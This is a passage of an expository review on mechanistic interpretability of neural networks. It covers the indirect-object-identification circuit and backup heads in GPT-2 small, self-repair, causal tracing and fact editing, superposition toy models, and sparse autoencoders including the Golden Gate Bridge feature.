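A head can affect the answer directly, through what it adds to the final vector, or indirectly, through later heads that read its output. Wang and colleagues separated these routes with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output along chosen paths with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the score difference fell sharply, the path had carried information about the names. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those, working back toward the input.

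They also ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that follow the same pattern but use three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information and removes the information about which name occurs twice. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From each word to the one before it | A record of the preceding word |
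| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | The same position, found by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | From the end of the sentence to the second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the end of the sentence to "Mary" | "Mary", as the answer |
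| Negative name movers | From the end of the sentence to "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varies from head to head | "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

The first five classes form a clear complex localization, in which the heads find the repeated name, exclude it and copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues tested several of the assigned functions separately. When they gave the name movers other names to copy, the right name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, they changed the position signal from these heads, which lowered the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

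The induction heads fit the scheme less well. Earlier research had found that such heads continue repeated patterns by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position. An induction head's contribution to a task therefore depends partly on which heads read its output.

If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

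### Three scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. The first is faithfulness, which requires the circuit to perform as well as the whole model when all heads outside the circuit are ablated. The circuit reached 87% of the original score difference. This figure somewhat overstates what the heads do on their own, because the neurons of every layer remained in place. Removing the neurons from any one layer after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when they were removed from all of those layers at once. Wang and colleagues did not explain what role these neurons play.

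Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. Remove the same set of heads K from both, and compare:

incompleteness = |score difference of the circuit without K − score difference of the model without K|

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could identify what the heads in them had in common.

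Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least when certain other heads have been removed. All the heads met this requirement, though some contributed only about 1% of the original score difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 points of the whole model, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the less complete circuit would have looked better. Matching a model's output on undamaged runs is weak evidence that a circuit contains all the right parts.

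### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three name movers at once, which in a simple chain should have blocked the answer, but the score difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model revealed other heads that now supplied the name, and the researchers added the eight strongest to the circuit. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favored "John".

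Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

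They tested factual recall with 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed the attention heads of one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation for its loss accounted for 92% of the variance.

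Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the removal of single heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They defined self-repair as the part of the expected loss that fails to appear:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 points and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3 points. The researchers found self-repair for many later heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

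One simple cause of self-repair is that a language model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length before computing its scores. Removing an attention head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. Suppose the parts add up to a score of 10, and a head that contributed 1 is removed. If the vector becomes 5% shorter, the score is 9 ÷ 0.95, or about 9.5, so nearly half of the loss is recovered although no other part has changed its output. In some models, only this rescaling follows the last heads, and removing those heads also produces self-repair.

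Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of words where the head matters most, a figure they called a rough guide. Self-repair is usually smaller than the head's direct effect, so rescaling may explain more than 30% of the self-repair in those cases.

Another cause is that some neurons normally cancel part of what a head contributes. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the total by only 0.3 points. The drop is small because the subtraction disappears too, not because another component replaces the head.

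### Standing by or pushing back

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the circuit in GPT-2 small to test whether the backup heads really change what they do. In their version of the task, removing the three name movers lowered the score difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the score difference fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response is a cause of the recovery. Rescaling can't account for most of this response, because the backups still showed about 80% of their growth in importance with rescaling switched off.

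An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, with and without a part. It can't distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from one whose output always varies in proportion to the other part's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal in steps. They used four larger models that had to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then measured how later parts responded as they moved these neurons from their normal activation toward the one for the opposite verdict. For most of the later parts, the result was close to a straight line:

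contribution = a + g × s

Here *s* is the strength of the signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favors neither verdict and −1 when it is reversed. Each part has a fixed *g* and two fixed values of *a*, one for true statements and one for false. If *a* is 1 and *g* is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model and 1 when *s* is 0. An experimenter who removed the signal would see the part switch from opposing to helping, although it followed the same rule throughout.

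Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative *g*. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, all with a negative *g*. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present. In their true-or-false task, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

"Opposition" is too strong a word for the backup heads, which already helped a little in Gong and colleagues' intact model. A negative *g* also describes a part that helps less while the signal is strong. But the main point agrees with their finding that the backups respond more as more name movers are removed. The dependence looks gradual rather than all-or-nothing. Three of the ten heads did not follow the line, however, so the explanation is incomplete even for this circuit.

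*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, into rescaling, weaker suppression by heads known to suppress answers, and the response of all other parts. When ten heads were removed, these other parts supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. The paper also reports repair when the heads stay in place but their weights are stored less precisely, so compensation is not just an artifact of deleting parts.

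### Redundant parts or an integrated system

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The additivity check therefore gives a positive interaction, equal to 0.9 times that sum (1.9 − 1 = 0.9).

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats such non-additivity as the characteristic sign of redundancy. These models certainly contain redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that an automatic search can return interchangeable circuits made of different parts, so a published circuit may be one of several. But the backups roughly tripled their contribution when the name movers were removed, so they are more than duplicates that were doing the same work all along.

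The choice of measure can also make independent parts look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies heads that favor a model's prior knowledge over what a picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases removing any one of them alone would not have. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. The heads need not be compensating for one another to produce this result. If three heads each add 2 points to an answer's lead of 5 over its rival, removing one leaves the answer unchanged and removing all three changes it, even though each head's effect on the score is independent of the others. Single removals in that study did reduce the lead, by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

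How much a backup head contributes depends on what the name movers are doing, which a list of separate tasks leaves out. The name movers don't depend on the backups in return, so the circuit is best described as a complex localization with some one-way integration. McGrath and colleagues also found that removing one attention layer affects only a few later ones, so the circuit's parts are less interdependent than the word "integrated" may suggest.

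Evidence for integration would be stronger if it came from undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence in five of seven model families. On ordinary text, each layer in much of the network partly reverses what the previous layer added. The pattern is absent early in training and develops later. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings of a word and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

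Correction during normal operation is closer to what Bechtel and Richardson had in mind than a backup that matters mainly after an ablation. But the correction runs in only one direction, although the paper's title says "each other." GPT-2 was one of the two model families that didn't show the correction pattern, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

Researchers corrected the account of this circuit but kept attention heads as its parts. Wang and colleagues added eight heads to the account, and later researchers worked out how the heads affect one another. Biochemists similarly went from describing a chain of reactions to asking how its later steps sustain the earlier ones.

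### Facts traced to the middle layers

In the same year, another group came closer to direct localization. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, requires three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal states.
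2. They add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the neurons' output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. Meng and colleagues proposed that neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention heads in later layers copy them to the end of the sentence.

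This account has two steps in sequence, but it attributes factual recall in general to one kind of component in one range of layers. Meng and colleagues also thought that any of the middle layers could store a given fact, so they did not claim that each fact is stored in only one place.

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues changed a fact by editing the weights of one layer. They treated a weight matrix *W* as a memory that turns a vector *k*, representing the subject, into a vector *v*, representing what the model knows about it. They searched for a *v* that would make the model answer "Paris", then changed *W* as little as possible so that it turned *k* into that *v*. On a standard test in GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of such edits succeeded, and they took this as confirmation that the middle layers store facts.

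Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best where tracing finds the fact. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each fact in several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

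These figures need to be interpreted with care because edits succeeded almost everywhere. The average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But these high success rates also undermine the original confirmation, because if an edit works in nearly every layer, its success in a middle layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Edits may work in so many layers because the method searches for whatever output of the chosen layer will produce the new answer, which can succeed even if the old answer came from somewhere else.

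Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where a model holds information. Their result does not show that facts are spread evenly through the network, or that the middle layers play no role in recalling them. When they made the editing task resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing predicted editing success somewhat better, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer that tracing identified.

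The result makes an orderly sequence harder to establish. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, so recall may not happen at the same stage for every fact. Because every layer adds to the same running vector, a later layer can supply or override an earlier layer's contribution. The layer that stores a fact, the layer whose state best restores it and the layer where an edit works best could all be different.

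## Superposition: why single neurons failed as parts

Wang and colleagues explained the attention heads behind one task in GPT-2 small, but not the neurons that the task also required. Most neurons in language models are hard to explain because they don't respond to a single recognizable thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal from *Zoom In* that such neurons result from superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they tested the idea in small networks whose features they chose.

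### The toy model

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden neurons, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

*W* is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns. Column *i* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer. *Wᵀ* is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to store it. The bias *b* adds a constant to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

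Each entry of *WᵀW* gives how much one feature contributes to the output for another. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every feature contributes only to its own output, and the network reconstructs the list perfectly. But *m* neurons allow only *m* directions at right angles. If there are more features than that, the network has to drop some or let their directions overlap, and features whose directions overlap interfere with each other.

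Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance *I* of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had five neurons to store 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the network can do no better than store the five most important features and drop the rest, however rarely the features are active. With a ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always active. As the features become active less often, it stores more than five, with the less important ones overlapping first.

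One network had two neurons to store five features. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller example to show why rarity matters. Suppose a network has one neuron for two features, each independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. If it stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, its expected squared error is *p*. If instead one feature raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it, the network fails only when both are active. They then cancel out and the network misses both, so the expected error is 2*p*². Sharing the neuron is better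 whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without.

### Five features in two neurons

The five directions in the pentagon lie 72° apart. If each has length 1, the contribution of one feature to another's output is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for the rest. The table gives the outputs when the active features have the value 1 and the bias is −0.31.

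| Active features | Stage | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | After | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before bias and ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | After | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Before bias and ReLU | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
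| 1 and 2 | After | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the bias removes the 0.31 at its two neighbors and the ReLU removes the negative numbers. Only the correct output remains, at 0.69 instead of 1. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate by making the directions slightly longer. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 again.

When features 1 and 3 are active together, each adds 0.31 to the output for feature 2, which lies between them, and each reduces the other's output to 0.19. After the bias and the ReLU, the network's output indicates feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. A better way of reading the hidden layer would not help, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2, which gives the hidden neurons the same activations as if feature 2 were active alone at 0.62.

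Features 1 and 2 don't cause this problem, because each offsets what the bias subtracts from the other. So whether overlap does harm depends on which features occur together. If each feature is active 10% of the time, about a fifth of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active 1% of the time, about one in fifty do. These directions are nearly separable parts only because the features are rarely active together.

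The pentagon also shows why the neurons are polysemantic. Suppose direction 1 lies along the axis of neuron A. The five features then change A's activation by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and they change B's by 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. Rotating the pentagon changes these numbers, but each neuron always responds to at least four features. A researcher who recorded neuron A would see its activation rise for features 1, 2 and 5 and might look for something they share, even though the features may have nothing in common. Ablating A would disturb all five features.

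One weakness of this example is that the two neurons' axes aren't special, since a rotated network would produce the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on each hidden neuron, which gives the axes a special role. In these networks, each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but every neuron was polysemantic when features were very rare. At intermediate levels of rarity, both kinds of neuron appeared in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1.

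### Wrong parts or no separable parts

On the superposition reading of polysemantic neurons, a network's functions are separable, but single neurons are the wrong parts to assign them to. This is more hopeful than another reading available to a researcher in 2022, who could have taken these neurons as evidence that networks lack separable functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture sets the axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not align. If so, the labels on polysemantic neurons were false localizations, and functions should be assigned to directions instead.

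The toy model supports this reading by showing that ordinary training can produce superposition. The hypothesis also fits several observations, such as InceptionV1 having more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features like floppy ears are presumably rarer than the edges that early layers detect. But this is a weak test, because researchers knew of polysemantic neurons before they built the toy model, and nobody had measured how rare the features were.

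The larger gap is that Elhage and colleagues made the toy features separable by generating them as separate numbers and training the network to restore each one. Their experiments show that separable features can underlie polysemantic neurons, but can't establish that they do in a language model. A network without separable features would probably have polysemantic neurons too.

To apply the toy model to real networks, one has to assume that most features are rarely active. This is plausible for many features of language, since few words in a text refer to any given person. Two further assumptions concern the form of the features:

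- **Decomposability:** the network's activations can be described by features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features.
- **Linearity:** each feature corresponds to a direction, and the activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value.

Elhage and colleagues gave reasons for the second assumption, that networks represent features as directions. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a neuron can pick out a direction with a single weighted sum, whereas a more complicated code would first have to be unpacked. Word vectors also provided evidence, since subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Later research found some features that lie along curves, so the assumption does not hold for all features.

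They argued for decomposability partly on practical grounds, writing that reverse engineering a network requires something like it. That is a good reason to look for separable features, but it is not evidence that such features exist. They were using decomposition as a heuristic, in Bechtel and Richardson's sense.

The definition of a feature made the assumption harder to test. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this was slightly circular. If no label fits a neuron, one can always suppose that a larger network would separate its functions. They listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions. Assuming that neurons were the wrong parts, rather than that networks had no separable parts, was a reasonable bet on a research strategy, but no one could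 yet check it in a real model.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Even if a network's features are separable, superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Rotating a layer, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, mixes features across neurons even when the features' directions stay at right angles.

Chance may also lead a neuron to represent several features. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty on activity during training kept them there.

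Under these explanations, too, neurons are the wrong parts, or at least badly assigned ones, but the remedies differ. If the features are merely rotated, a researcher needs no more directions than there are neurons. If chance is responsible, a different training method might give each feature its own neuron. Only superposition requires more directions than neurons. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and a list of neurons with mixed labels is not enough. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

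### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with absolute values. A network can compute an absolute value with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were rare enough, every neuron helped compute several absolute values.

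In a simpler network of this kind, they traced how two neurons cooperate. The first neuron receives feature *a* with weight 2 and feature *b* with weight −½. It passes its activation to output *a* with weight ½ and to output *b* with weight 2. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the activation is 2, so output *a* correctly receives 1, but output *b* receives 4 when it should receive nothing. A second neuron strongly suppresses output *b* for the same input, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

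The suppressing neuron's task cannot be described without mentioning the other neuron's error. The network looks like an integrated system when it is described in terms of neurons, even though it performs two separate calculations in terms of features. How decomposable a network appears can therefore depend on which parts a researcher chooses, and this is the strongest point in favor of the "wrong parts" reading.

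Later attempts to produce such computation through training had mixed results. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply the ReLU rule to each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to a side connection that mixed other features into the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

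In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the side connection. When trained on the usual squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. For example, an error of 1 on half the features and none on the rest gives nearly the same average square as an error of 0.7 on all of them (0.5 and 0.49), but the average fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.24.

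In the resulting network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test whether the set identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature had caused and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from the list of sets and three numbers, and the rebuilt network's error was 1.13 times that of the original. Ignoring half the features gave an error about 28 times as large.

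The experiment is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the swap test shows that the sets of neurons perform the functions attributed to them. But having more features than neurons isn't enough to produce it, since the result depended on how error was measured. Language models normally aren't trained with either of these two error measures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their computation works this way.

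Superposition also has theoretical limits. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that must be able to perform any task from certain families of logical tasks. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, but the number such a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width. A network built for one particular task may do better.

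Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a layer must be for later units to detect every pair of active features. Because all the units read the same overlapping directions, an unlucky input can cause many errors at once. A layer may therefore need to be wider for the average number of errors to approach zero than for nearly every input to produce no errors.

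That a researcher can read a function from a layer is also weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a researcher can read whether any two features are both active even from suitable random, untrained layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that a claim about a trained model needs evidence about what the later layers do with the result.

### Evidence from larger models and real text

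Researchers can test some of the toy model's predictions without knowing a model's features. In one version, the error falls in proportion to one over the layer's width, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.91 to publicly available language models. The agreement is encouraging, but they treated each word fragment as a feature and examined only the final step, which turns the model's vector into scores for the next word. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves out the intermediate layers.

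Superposition should also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. If directions overlap, an attacker can combine small changes to many features that all push the same output. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. In small networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), attacks stopped working once there was a dimension for every class. The results were less clear in image models. Attack patterns matched the overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed a layer, but this is a correlation, and adversarial examples may have other causes.

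Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their neurons on each input and can therefore have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

Overlap also makes weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, *WᵀW* contains a connection of 0.31 between features 1 and 2, although no task requires one. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such connections a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behavior on one example. Replacing neurons with directions isn't enough to restore the method that worked for curve circuits, because some of the weights between directions may be by-products of overlap.

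The toy model's account of how features are arranged has needed the most revision. When features are independent, training spreads their directions apart to limit interference. But in real language models, related features often form clusters, and the months of the year form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reproduced both patterns by training the toy model on real text. Each feature recorded whether a particular word, out of 10,000 common ones, appeared in a passage from Wikipedia.

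Words that occur together reinforced each other's outputs, as features 1 and 2 do in the pentagon. For instance, "December" in the input added to the output for "Christmas". Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features represented in similar directions when they could not all be at right angles, but Prieto and colleagues showed how much a network can gain from this in realistic data. The clusters were clearest when the hidden layer was small or when training penalized large weights, as language model training commonly does.

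This helps explain what researchers see in language models, but it weakens the idea that features are independent parts. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network's outputs accounted for more than half of the variation in ordinary passages but almost none when the word appeared alone. The other words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A researcher who tested that direction in isolation would have concluded that the network had not stored the word.

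## Sparse autoencoders: new parts and their failures

If a language model stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. Olah and colleagues had proposed either unfolding a trained network or using special training to prevent polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave up on special training because individual neurons could still be polysemantic even in models trained to use only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition.

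In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the network can predict the next word with certainty in a quarter of cases and has to split its probability evenly among three words in the rest. Its average loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Language-model training therefore favors the neuron that turns on for two features.

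The remaining option was unfolding, and by 2023 several groups were using the same tool for it, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained after the language model, that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used handles each vector of activations *x* in three steps:

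1. The encoder computes one number for each feature *i*, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ). The weights *eᵢ* and the bias *bᵢ* are learned.
2. The resulting list of numbers is the sparse code. Most of them are zero, and a feature counts as active if its number is positive.
3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's number by that feature's direction *dᵢ* and adds the results to a constant vector *c*. The sum, x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, is the reconstruction of *x*.

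Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimize a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Multiplying by the length of *dᵢ* prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by making every *fᵢ* smaller and every direction longer. The loss contains no labels and no information about how the activations affect the model's output.

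The pentagon from the toy model shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the five correct directions, each of length 1, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Its two neighbors, each at 1.62, would add up to the same activations. The penalty is λ × 1 for the correct answer and λ × 3.24 for the other, so training pushes toward the correct one. When features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, however, feature 2 alone gives the same activations with less than a third of the penalty, so training pushes toward that wrong answer. Like superposition, the method therefore depends on features seldom being active together.

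### What the first autoencoders found

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors to learn between 512 and 131,072 features, and focused on a run with 4,096. One author rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single function when a researcher checks only the strongest examples. The team considered a rating above 8 quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not even guess what a typical neuron represented.

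In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two larger models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and automated the rating. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, the features scored far higher than neurons, random directions or the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Individual scores also varied widely. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

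They also returned to indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Replacing a few autoencoder features with those from another sentence moved the model's predictions closer to its predictions for that sentence than replacing the same number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They described this as localizing the behavior more tightly.

Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each word fragment. Some features responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. One feature responded to a misspelled variable, a division by zero and other errors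 in code, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the researchers fixed this feature at a high value while the model processed correct code, the model's output described an error that did not exist.

The best-known feature responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team fixed it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put such a model online for 24 hours. Its post *Golden Gate Claude* attributes the concept to "a specific combination of neurons".

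### A function assigned to a direction

Calling this direction the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a localization, since it assigns a function to a part. The part is spread over many neurons, but Bechtel and Richardson's definition allows for that. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the feature for text in Arabic script has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activation follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of languages, so examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed the feature.

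The claim that a feature recognizes the Golden Gate Bridge is narrower than the one about the sentiment neuron. Recognizing the bridge is one small component task, so this is not direct localization. An autoencoder produces a long list of parts with proposed tasks, as Bau and colleagues' labels did for neurons, but neither method shows how the tasks combine.

Steering is weaker evidence for a feature's assigned function than it looks. Setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which a direction mixes two components. The first follows the concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activations along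 this direction passes the signal from the first component to the second, so the answer changes by a route the model does not normally use.

Ablation at normal activation levels is better evidence. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature on text where it was active, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder is trained without information about such effects, so the match between what activates the feature and its effect on the output is unlikely to be an artifact of the method.

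A feature's name can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues found that weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, but argued in the same paper that specificity matters most for the strongest activations, because these influence the model most. This is reasonable for explaining what the model writes about the bridge, but a researcher who uses the feature as a detector will get many false alarms.

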